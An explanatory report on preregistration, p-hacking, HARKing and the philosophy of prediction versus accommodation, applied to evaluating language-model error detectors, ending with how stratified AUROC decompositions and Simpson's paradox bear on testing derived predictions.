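# Preregistration and theory-derived predictions in machine learning evaluation

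## What it means to fix a prediction before measuring

Preregistration means writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated record before anyone collects or sees the data. A theory-derived prediction is a claim about a measurement's result that follows from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone recorded it in advance. Both matter in machine learning when researchers claim that a language model fails in a particular way, or that a procedure can catch such failures.

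Suppose two teams want to tell a language model's true answers from its false ones. The search team records forty statistics from inside the model while it answers a few hundred questions, compares each with the answer key, and finds one that is higher on false answers. The theory team starts from an assumption, such as that a model gives a sentence more probability the more often similar sentences occurred in its training text. If so, true answers should get higher probability than false ones on facts that most text states correctly. This difference should disappear on popular misconceptions, and false answers may even get the higher probability, because people repeat the false sentence most often. The theory team can make these predictions before it measures anything.

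The search team's statistic may be a real discovery. But if none of the forty statistics was related to truth, and each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of passing a significance test by luck, at least one would pass about 87 percent of the time. The theory team tested a single statistic and named the questions on which it should fail, so its prediction is much less likely to succeed by luck, though philosophers dispute how much extra credit an advance prediction deserves. But a reader who sees only the theory team's finished paper cannot tell whether the team made its assumption before or after seeing the numbers.

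### From drug trials to psychology

Registration began in medicine, out of concern that trials with unflattering results went unreported. A US law of 1997 first required researchers to register trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened as a general registry in 2000, according to the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*. Registration stayed largely voluntary until 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made it a condition of publication. Under the policy in ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, its eleven member journals would consider a trial that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 only if the investigators had registered it by the time enrollment began. The registry had to be free and open to the public, and the entry had to state the hypothesis and define the primary and secondary outcome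 measures.

A preregistration helps only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* recounts how Goldacre and colleagues did this for 76 trials that five leading medical journals had published within six weeks. They found high rates of outcome switching, where the reported outcome differs from the registered one, and some of the journals were reluctant to print letters about it.

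Psychologists took up preregistration after several embarrassments close together. In 2011 the most prestigious journal in social psychology published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people responding to future events, and the results did not replicate. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) lists Bem's article, fraud cases and a failure to replicate one of the field's most famous findings among the events that made psychologists question their methods. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a site where researchers can lock and time-stamp a plan, opened in 2012. AsPredicted, which asks eight short questions and produces a one-page document, followed in December 2015. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports more than 100,000 public registrations on the OSF. Machine learning researchers have held workshops and proposed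 templates, but AI research venues did not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025).

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcomes. Researchers usually post the plan to an independent registry, which preserves it and makes it findable, sometimes after an embargo. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also lists a duty to report every planned analysis, including those that found nothing. Plans may still change. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who means to test 100 infants, can recruit only 60, and finds that some of them fall asleep. She can report the changes and her reasons, and readers can compare them with the original plan to judge how much they weaken the study.

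### P-hacking and HARKing

P-hacking means running several analyses of the same data and reporting only those that reached statistical significance, usually a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. So with that threshold, a researcher who runs one test on pure noise gets a false positive 5 percent of the time, and a researcher who can choose among several analyses gets one more often.

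In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how far flexible data collection and analysis raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 per scenario. Measuring two outcomes, and testing each one and their average, raised the rate to 9.5 percent. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7 percent, optionally controlling for gender to 11.7 percent, and optionally dropping one of three conditions to 12.6 percent. With all four options combined, 60.7 percent of the simulated experiments produced at least one significant result.

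Nelson and colleagues also used p-hacking to produce a false result with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and gave their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the analysis showed that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Any one of the choices behind such a result can look reasonable, which is why Nelson and colleagues regard p-hacking as something honest researchers do, and say they did it themselves for many years.

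Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defines HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, as presenting a post hoc hypothesis, one that the results suggested, as if it had come first. In a typical case from FORRT's *HARKing*, a glossary entry from an open-science training group, researchers run subgroup analyses, find an effect in one subgroup, and write an introduction with a hypothesis to match. The post hoc explanation may well be right, but the same data cannot both suggest it and test it.

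HARKing also does not require bad faith. People who have seen a result tend to feel they would have expected it, especially when their prediction was vague. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit on one, and then decides that this was the relevant one.

Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance, while exploratory analysis looks for new hypotheses. Nelson and colleagues write that preregistrations "do not tie researchers' hands, but merely uncover readers' eyes." Researchers who preregister can still explore as much as they like, provided they label the exploration.

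### What a held-out test set does and leaves open

A model overfits when it picks up accidents of the examples it learned from and then does badly on new ones. Machine learning's standard defense is the held-out test set, so someone trained in the field might think preregistration unnecessary. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe the test set as the last of three portions of data. Researchers fit candidate models to a training set, pick the best one on a validation set, and measure its performance on a test set they have not used before. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions with an agreed scoring rule that lets different teams compare their models.

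The systems tested in this report are often detectors, which give each model output a score meant to separate one kind of output, such as false answers, from the rest. Some detectors use only the text. Others use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input) to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true.

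The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a detector of false answers might score two false answers (the positive cases) 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. It orders five of the six pairs of one false and one true answer correctly, because 0.9 is higher than all three true answers' scores and 0.4 is higher than two of them. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

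A test set would help the search team a good deal. If the team chose its best statistic on one batch of questions and then tried it once on a fresh batch, a statistic that had only been lucky would fall back to around 0.5. But as Hofman and colleagues point out, a team that sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the detector and tests again on the same questions no longer has an unbiased estimate.

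Even when everyone uses the test set properly, several choices remain open, including the metric. Suppose the detector above flags every answer that scores over 0.5. It catches one false answer, misses the other, and raises one false alarm, so it is right on three answers out of five. A detector that flagged nothing would do equally well. Scores with a good AUROC can therefore look worthless when judged by accuracy. Hofman and colleagues give a larger example from research on predicting how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can reach an accuracy close to 100 percent, mainly because so few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A team that tried both could publish the first model and leave out the second without misusing the test data.

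In many studies of language models, the researcher trains nothing, but writes prompts, gives them to a finished model and records its behavior. Vaccaro observes that such work has no test set to hold out, because the experiment is the evaluation. The researcher can still vary the wording of the prompt, the model and its version, the randomness of its output, the rule for retrying after a refusal and the rule for turning free text into data. Each new combination takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a new experiment on human subjects takes weeks. The discarded combinations don't appear in the paper, which may report results from one company's model without mentioning that the researchers also tried two others.

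Fixing a prediction also includes choosing the subgroup it applies to. A detector with an overall AUROC of 0.5 may reach 0.7 on history questions by chance, and some topic will usually stand out if the team checks enough of them. The team can use a fresh test set to detect such a chance result only if it picks the topic before looking at that set.

The search team explains its statistic only after testing it. If the statistic scores 0.8 on fresh questions, it separates true answers from false ones on questions of that kind. The team may then write that the statistic measures the model's uncertainty, its memory of the training text, or something else. The score would be the same under any of these explanations, so it cannot support one over the others.

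### Derived, registered, both or neither

Fixing a prediction in advance thus means both deriving it from assumptions and recording it before measuring. Discussions of preregistration often conflate these two steps. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates two questions a researcher can ask. The first is whether the data influenced the theoretical prediction, in which case they cannot test the theory. The second is whether the data influenced the choice of statistical test, in which case the false-positive rate is unknown. Registering a prediction addresses the first problem, and registering an analysis plan addresses the second. She adds that students confuse the two and come to believe that a result is more robust because they guessed it correctly beforehand.

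In *Reply to Ledgerwood*, Nosek and colleagues accepted much of this argument but held that a prediction without an analysis plan is "inert", because nobody has specified how the data will be used to test it. That seems right, so this report uses "registered prediction" only for a prediction that includes the result that would count against it. The reply also gives an example of registration without theory, in which a researcher registers a two-sided test of whether two groups differ but doesn't predict which will score higher. The test can produce a valid p-value, but it doesn't test a theory.

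A reader can check whether a prediction follows from a theory by going through the steps of the argument, even years later. But the argument doesn't show whether the prediction was registered before the measurement, so the reader also needs the dates. Either team from the beginning of this section could have a prediction that is both derived and registered, only derived, only registered, or neither.

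| | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | The theory team posts its prediction, misconceptions included, before measuring | The theory team works out the same prediction but publishes it only with the results |
| Not derived | The search team posts a plan to retest its best statistic on fresh questions, with no account of why it should work | The search team reports the best of its forty statistics |

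Real studies can move between these positions. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of language-model agents that debate a claim while each reads only some of the others' messages. Fukushima used measurements on single agents to calculate that a group should be unable to settle on the wrong answer once its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 sources. Fukushima registered this figure before running any groups, and the prediction failed. Fukushima then repeated the calculation using a separate measurement for each claim, and it reproduced the outcomes. Both calculations are derivations, but only the first was recorded before the runs.

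Predictions derived from theory may be the rarer kind. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) describes large parts of natural language processing (NLP) as pre-theoretical, meaning that researchers have observed effects but have no theory of why they occur. These researchers can still register plans, but they have little to derive predictions from.

Registration also varies in how much an outsider can check. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study built around a language model tuned for longevity, the researchers froze their plan on October 26, 2026 and published its hash (a short string computed from the file that changes if the contents do), but only their private repository records the time. A reader with a copy of the plan can confirm that it is the same file but has to trust the researchers about the date. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of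 how models write code when given an identity to play, relies on a cryptographically signed entry made at least 24 hours before the main run, but outsiders cannot verify the signature from the released materials. A registry such as the OSF or AsPredicted supplies the date itself, though a dishonest researcher can still run the study first and register it afterwards, as *Preregistering NLP research* acknowledges.

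## Why a prediction made in advance counts for more, and when it does not

Registering a prediction and checking its date are worth the effort only if the prediction's timing affects how strongly its success supports the theory behind it. The argument that it does rests on two claims. The first is that a result supports a theory when the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. The second is that researchers who choose what to report after seeing their data can produce impressive results whether or not their theory is true.

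### How much a successful prediction adds

Suppose a theory H predicts a result E. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|not H), is the probability of seeing E if H is true divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. When E occurs, a reader should multiply the odds on H by this ratio. If E was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a reader gives the theory team's assumption about training text a 20 percent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4). The team might predict only that true answers will tend to get more probability than false ones. Many theories imply that, so the reader might give the prediction a 95 percent chance of success if the assumption is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds by about 1.2, which raises the reader's confidence in the assumption from 20 percent to 23 percent.

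Or the team might predict that true answers will get more probability on ordinary facts but less on popular misconceptions. If the reader expects this pattern with 80 percent probability if the assumption is true and 5 percent if it is false, the ratio is 16. A success raises the reader's odds from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20 to 80 percent confidence. A failure lowers that confidence from 20 to about 5 percent.

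These figures are invented, and in practice P(E|not H) is hard to estimate because it covers every other way the result could arise. For example, longer sentences usually get a lower total probability, and the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often longer than the misconception. A reader who noticed this might raise the estimate from 5 percent to 40 percent, which would lower the ratio from 16 to 2.

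Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a "risky prediction", one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He admired Einstein's theory of relativity for this reason. It implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different number.

Predictions that name only a direction carry much less risk. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better measurement has opposite effects in the two fields. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so more precise instruments narrow the range of results it can survive. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups hardly ever have exactly the same average, so a large enough study will find a significant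 difference, and a false theory has a chance approaching one half of predicting its direction correctly. The likelihood ratio then cannot go much above 2, however many people take part. Meehl (1990) added that a significant result counts against a strong theory, because it shows a departure from the predicted number, while researchers with a weak theory count a significant result as a success.

The same thing happens with large benchmarks. With ten thousand questions, almost any two prompts will show a statistically significant difference in accuracy, so someone who predicts that prompt A will beat prompt B has a 50% chance of being right even if the reasoning behind the prediction is wrong.

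### What hidden choices take away

P(E|not H) also rises with the number of results researchers looked at before choosing one to report. If a team runs twenty independent tests on pure noise at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The chance is lower if the tests overlap, but it still rises as the team adds tests.

Suppose a team plans a single test, which would detect a real effect 80 percent of the time. A significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not (0.80/0.05). If the team instead runs twenty such tests, with at most one real effect among them, it will get at least one significant result 92 percent of the time when there is a real effect and 64 percent of the time when there is none, a ratio of about 1.4. A paper that mentions only the successful test looks the same whether the team ran one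 test or twenty, so its reader cannot tell whether to multiply the odds that there is a real effect by 16 or by 1.4.

The harm comes from concealing the other nineteen tests, since a reader who knows about them can correct for them. If the team reports all twenty and requires a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), the chance of any false positive falls back to just under 5 percent. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi gives the example of a paper that reports twenty coin flips alternating perfectly between heads and tails. But the registered plan called for 35 flips, and the author left out fifteen of them. The full sequence has no pattern.

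### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call fitting a theory to known data accommodation, and since the nineteenth century they have argued about whether it supports a theory as much as a successful prediction does. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, Keynes believed that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support. On this view, a guess made without such a reason gains no support from being made in advance.

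Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when the data don't fit. Lakatos accepted such adjustments as long as each new version also predicted a novel fact, one that nobody had expected, and some of these predictions were confirmed. Choi describes a case that fits this standard well. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the astronomer John Adams kept Newton's law of gravitation and supposed that an unknown planet lay further out. This assumption accommodated the motion of Uranus, but it also predicted a new planet, Neptune, which Galle then saw through a telescope.

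Lakatos's rule depends on when people learned a fact, which can give odd results. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still took the explanation as strong support for his theory. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore asked instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory, which Einstein had not. But this makes support depend on how the theorist arrived at the theory. Alan Musgrave imagined two scientists who independently arrive at the same theory, one by fitting two sets of data and the other by fitting only one of them. The set that only the first scientist fitted would then support the theory when the second scientist proposes it, but not when the first does.

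Worrall later answered by asking whether anyone *needs* the data to construct the theory. His standard example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each color. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes. The pattern then fits the theory perfectly, but it gives someone who doubts the wave theory no reason to accept it, because the physicists needed the pattern to determine the wavelength. If they then use that wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, the result supports the wave theory itself.

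The theory team could be in either position. If it uses the ordinary facts to estimate how steeply a model's probabilities rise with the frequency of similar text, the fit on those facts would support the estimate only for readers who already accept the assumption behind it. If the team then uses the same estimate to correctly predict the results for the misconceptions, that would support the assumption itself.

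Patrick Maher tried to show that timing matters too. In his thought experiment, one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another watches the flips and writes them down. Both then predict heads on the next flip. Most people trust the predictor more, and Maher argues that this is because 99 successes are evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. The person who only watched then seems about as trustworthy as the predictor. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that Maher's analysis does not show that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way.

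*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the explanation most familiar in machine learning, which is that a theory built to fit known data may overfit. Data contain noise, so a good theory will almost never fit them perfectly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through ten points exactly, but it will follow the noise and miss the eleventh. The paper suggests that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a bad method only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting. Held-out test sets are one way to guard against it.

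### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing explains why searching through data is usually dangerous but sometimes harmless. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Mayo argues that a hypothesis built to fit the data can pass such a test, although some people object that it was bound to fit. It was bound to fit whatever the data turned out to be, but that does not mean it was bound to fit even if it were false. For example, a teacher who averages a class's SAT scores gets the result entirely from the data, yet the result could hardly fit the scores if it were wrong.

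*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives two more cases. Mayo once worked out what had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. Police who search an entire DNA database for a match have also not named their suspect in advance. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each person and the database holds a million people, the search has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false match. The risk is far higher with twenty tests at the 5 percent level, which have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

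The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts these cases with a study of how infants' nursing, weaning and toilet training relate to later traits such as nail biting. The researchers compared so many experiences with so many traits that some high correlations were likely to appear by chance. A correlation picked from the results therefore had not passed a severe test.

Mayo also notes a tension between severity and likelihood. On a strict likelihood approach, a given correlation in that study has the same likelihood ratio whether the researchers named it beforehand or found it among hundreds. The calculation with twenty tests avoids this problem by defining E as what a reader of the paper learns, which is that the team got *some* significant result. A reader who could see all the data, and had settled in advance how plausible every hypothesis was, would not need to know when the prediction was made,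 but few readers are in that position.

### Whether the date matters at all

Worrall holds that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first, and Mayo holds that it matters only when it affects the severity of the test. This seems to undercut preregistration, because a registry certifies only a date. Donkin and Szollosi draw that conclusion in *Unpacking the Disagreement*. They argue that when an explanation devised after an experiment has implications beyond the result it was meant to explain, researchers can check those implications against existing observations. In their view, an explanation that survives this check is as good as one proposed earlier.

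They are right about the logic. Their opponent in this exchange, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, agrees that temporal order is irrelevant, provided that nobody used the data to develop the theory. But this condition is hard to check. A theorist who has seen a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing, and a reader has even less to go on. A registration that predates the data is evidence about how the researchers worked, because they could not have fitted the theory to results that did not exist yet.

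How much it matters that a prediction was made in advance depends on what else the reader can find out. Someone who derives a prediction today about benchmark scores published two years ago may be testing it fairly, but will struggle to convince others, since most people in the field have seen those scores. Testing the prediction on new questions, or on a model released after the derivation, would remove that doubt.

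Choi sees a further use for registries, based on Maher's idea that successful predictions reveal a reliable method. To judge reliability, a reader needs to see the failures as well as the successes, and journals publish few failures. A registry could supply them, though at present it does so imperfectly. Ensinck and Lakens, whom Choi cites, estimated that close to half of the studies preregistered on the OSF remain unpublished, often because the results were not clearly positive. But a reader can at least see that those studies were planned.

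### Guesses and derivations

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues make a different argument against preregistration in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best". If a random guess about an experiment's outcome comes true, they argue, nobody would rely on it for the next experiment, and preregistering the guess would not improve it. They say the important thing is how well a theory is connected to the statistical test. A strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so researchers don't have to choose among many.

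Wagenmakers replied to the first version in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He concedes that registration cannot make up for weak theory, but denies that strong theory makes registration unnecessary. Astrophysicists have far better theories than psychologists, and they still use blinded analysis, fixing their procedure before they can see the real values. He also challenges the critics to name a psychological theory that leaves no room for alternative analyses, and expects that they cannot.

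Donkin and Szollosi reply that registration removes only one kind of bias, since researchers' favorite theories also shape the questions they ask and the experiments they design. That's true, but it doesn't answer the challenge. The theory team's assumption fixes the direction of the result and the questions on which it should flip, which rules out most of what the search team could do. It does not determine which misconceptions to include, whether to add or average the probabilities of the words in an answer, or how to treat questions the model refuses to answer. Each of these choices could turn an AUROC of 0.52 into 0.48, and a registered plan can settle them in advance.

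The objection does hold against treating registration as a mark of quality. If a registered guess with two possible outcomes would come true half the time even if the theory were false, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 2. Only a better theory can raise that ratio, though registration can keep it from shrinking.

### Whether registration changes what researchers publish

If registration curbs p-hacking and HARKing, registered studies should report fewer positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, tested this with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before the researchers collect data. They found positive results for the first hypothesis in 44 percent of 71 registered reports and 96 percent of 152 ordinary psychology papers.

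Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which would lower the 44 percent rate of positive results there without any change in how they analyze data. The 96 percent rate in ordinary papers is harder to explain without bias. In an unbiased literature, even tests that never missed a real effect would reach that rate only if about 96 percent of the hypotheses were true. But registration isn't the only difference between registered reports and ordinary papers. Reviewers of registered reports also improve the plan, and the journal can't reject the paper because the result is dull.

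van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out for this reason. They took 193 psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration and matched each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. From the premise that registration prevents p-hacking and HARKing, they derived the prediction that registered studies would have a lower share of positive results, and they registered it on the OSF, where anyone can read it. It failed. The shares were 69 percent for registered studies and 68 percent for the others. Average effect sizes were smaller in registered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant.

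The null result in this study, which critics often cite, is imprecise: its 99 percent confidence interval is compatible with a registered share of roughly 55 to 79 percent. The two groups also needed different counting rules. For registered studies, the team counted results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. The unregistered studies had no plan, so the team counted nearly every result not labeled as exploratory or as a check. This may have lowered the unregistered share by including minor tests. Researchers who register their studies may also differ from those who don't.

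Van den Akker and colleagues found two of the benefits they had predicted. Among registered studies, 55 percent based their sample size on a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect, compared with 23 percent of unregistered studies. Registered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

A newer comparison comes from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examined a registry at Edinburgh whose administrators review every confirmatory plan, request revisions to almost all of them, and don't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Results supported 16 of 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals. Even the registered rate is higher than chance alone should produce. Watt helped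 found the registry, and the comparison was itself exploratory. Still, parapsychology is a useful check because, if psychic abilities don't exist, nearly all of its positive results must come from chance, bias or faulty experiments.

The table adds two comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues describe, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Kind of registration |
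|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Registered reports |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Registered reports and ordinary registrations |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Registered reports and ordinary registrations |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Ordinary registrations only |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% | Registry with review |

The gap is missing only where nobody had to review the plan. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve real scrutiny. Five comparisons with different counting rules can't establish that, but studies of what happens after registration suggest the same. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers a project in which independent teams rechecked articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024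 and 2025. Of 50 articles with a preregistered study, 42 departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of their departures. More than 90 percent of the plans specified the hypotheses, main outcome and statistical model, but fewer than half covered data cleaning, and fewer than a tenth included a method of correcting for testing several hypotheses.

*When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* (Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues, 2026) describes uptake in the life sciences as low. One preprint compared 22 preregistered animal studies with 13 papers by the same authors and 20 from the same journals, scoring each on how completely it reported its methods. The registered papers averaged 0.79 out of 1, against 0.64 and 0.59 for the other two groups. The preprint was titled as evidence that preregistration works, but Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) objected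 in *PREreview of Preregistration Works* that the design could not show this. Teams that choose to register may already report their work more carefully. The reviewers also highlighted a finding the preprint had played down, that the researchers had not disclosed 21.5 percent of their deviations from their registered plans and had justified only 3.4 percent.

Supporters of registration have sometimes overstated the evidence too. Choi recounts that in 2023 Protzko and colleagues credited a package of rigorous methods, including preregistration, with producing highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that the study had no control condition and that the team had not preregistered its main claim about preregistration, and the journal retracted the paper.

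In October 2026 the psychologist Luke Conway, who had cited the matched comparison of 193 pairs against preregistration, replied to its supporters in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, 2026). He grants that preregistration can serve a small role in quality control, but calls the panic behind it largely manufactured, and argues that if there was no replication crisis, the movement has lost its premise. Nine days later Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reported on a large project in *Nature* that found similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Those results make it hard to maintain that there was nothing to fix, but they don't show that preregistration is the right fix, since a finding can fail to replicate because the sample was small, the theory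 was wrong or the second experiment differed from the first.

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz quotes Daniel Lakens, who defends preregistration. Lakens thinks it is too early to test whether registered studies are less biased, because many plans are vague and many researchers depart from them. This is reasonable, but it could excuse any disappointing result unless someone specifies how detailed a plan has to be. Maziarz cites one study that comes close to doing so, a 2024 comparison of field experiments in economics, in which Brodeur and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking.

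Maziarz doubts that even perfect plans would be enough. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can reverse a result. Researchers can therefore register whichever design seems likely to contradict the literature, follow the plan exactly, and publish. He calls this pre-hacking. A field could fill up with careful registered studies that disagree, and readers could not tell what the disagreements mean without a theory of which design changes should matter.

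## How a stratified analysis tests a derived prediction

A theory is easier to test when it implies where an effect should appear and where it should vanish or reverse. The theory team from the first section expects true answers to get more probability than false ones on ordinary facts, but not on popular misconceptions. An average over all the questions could be the same whether or not this is true. The team therefore needs a stratified analysis, which sorts the questions into groups, or strata, and compares the results between them.

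When an effect differs between strata, statisticians call the difference an interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a paper on clinical trials, distinguishes two kinds. In a quantitative interaction, a treatment helps every group, but some more than others. In a qualitative interaction, it helps one group but has no effect on another, or harms it. The theory team predicts a qualitative interaction. This is riskier than predicting a quantitative one, because most effects vary somewhat in size between groups, while few rival theories imply that this effect should vanish specifically on misconceptions.

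### How group scores combine into an overall AUROC

The theory team can turn its assumption into a detector that flags answers to which the model gives low probability. Suppose 60 percent of the false answers are ordinary mistakes and 40 percent are misconceptions, and the team compares both kinds with the same set of true answers. The detector reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on the ordinary mistakes and 0.50 on the misconceptions. A random false answer is an ordinary mistake 60 percent of the time and a misconception 40 percent of the time, so the overall AUROC is

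0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74.

The same reasoning works for any number of groups. If group k makes up a share p_k of the positive cases and the detector has an AUROC of A_k on it, the overall AUROC is p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + p_nA_n.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 on each kind of false answer would also have an overall AUROC of 0.74. If the team's theory implies 0.90 and 0.50 for the two kinds, and a rival theory implies 0.74 for both, the overall figure is equally likely under both theories (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the team needs the group values to distinguish them.

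Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *The Detectability Gap* and report figures that can be used to check it. They asked language models each factual question three times and used disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. On a set of trivia questions, the model LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer in 77.4 percent of its errors. The AUROC was 0.506 on these errors and 0.963 on the rest. The formula gives 0.609, which matches the overall value they report. Another model, Dream, mostly repeated one wrong answer in only 30.3 percent of its errors. Its AUROCs for the two groups were 0.511 and 0.881, so the formula gives about 0.77 overall. The detector's overall score is much higher on Dream than on LLaDA entirely because the two models have a different mix of errors.

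A difference in mix can even reverse a comparison. In these invented figures, the detector does better on both kinds of error when model Y makes them, and still does worse on model Y overall:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.85 (80% of errors) | 0.90 (30% of errors) |
| Misconceptions | 0.45 (20% of errors) | 0.50 (70% of errors) |
| All errors | 0.77 | 0.62 |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, though *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Pearson and Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900. A famous real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44.5 percent of male applicants and 30.4 percent of female applicants. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) traces the gap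 to large departments that admitted many of their applicants and drew mostly men, rather than to bias within departments.

The overall figure and the group figures are all correct. The overall figure, 0.62, indicates how well the detector will catch model Y's errors in the mix that the model normally produces. Testing a theory about kinds of error requires the group figures in the other two rows.

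An average can also hide an effect completely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such spillover, but splitting them by context revealed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### When the negative cases fall into groups too

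The simple formula assumes that every group of false answers faces the same true answers. If the team sorts the true answers by topic as well, a false answer about a misconception can face a true answer from its own stratum or from the other one. Let p_i be the share of positive cases in stratum i, q_j the share of negative cases in stratum j, and A_ij the chance that a positive from i scores above a negative from j. With two strata,

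AUROC = p₁q₁A₁₁ + p₁q₂A₁₂ + p₂q₁A₂₁ + p₂q₂A₂₂.

The middle terms are cross terms, which compare cases from different strata. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical machine learning, used this two-group version. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the decomposition for any number of groups and give an example with six items. The first group has positives scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scored 0.4. The second has a positive scored 0.6 and negatives scored 0.7 and 0.3. The detector orders eight of the nine positive-negative pairs correctly, for an overall AUROC of 0.889. Its one mistake, 0.6 against 0.7, is within the second group, where the AUROC is only 0.5. The detector correctly orders all five pairs that cross groups.

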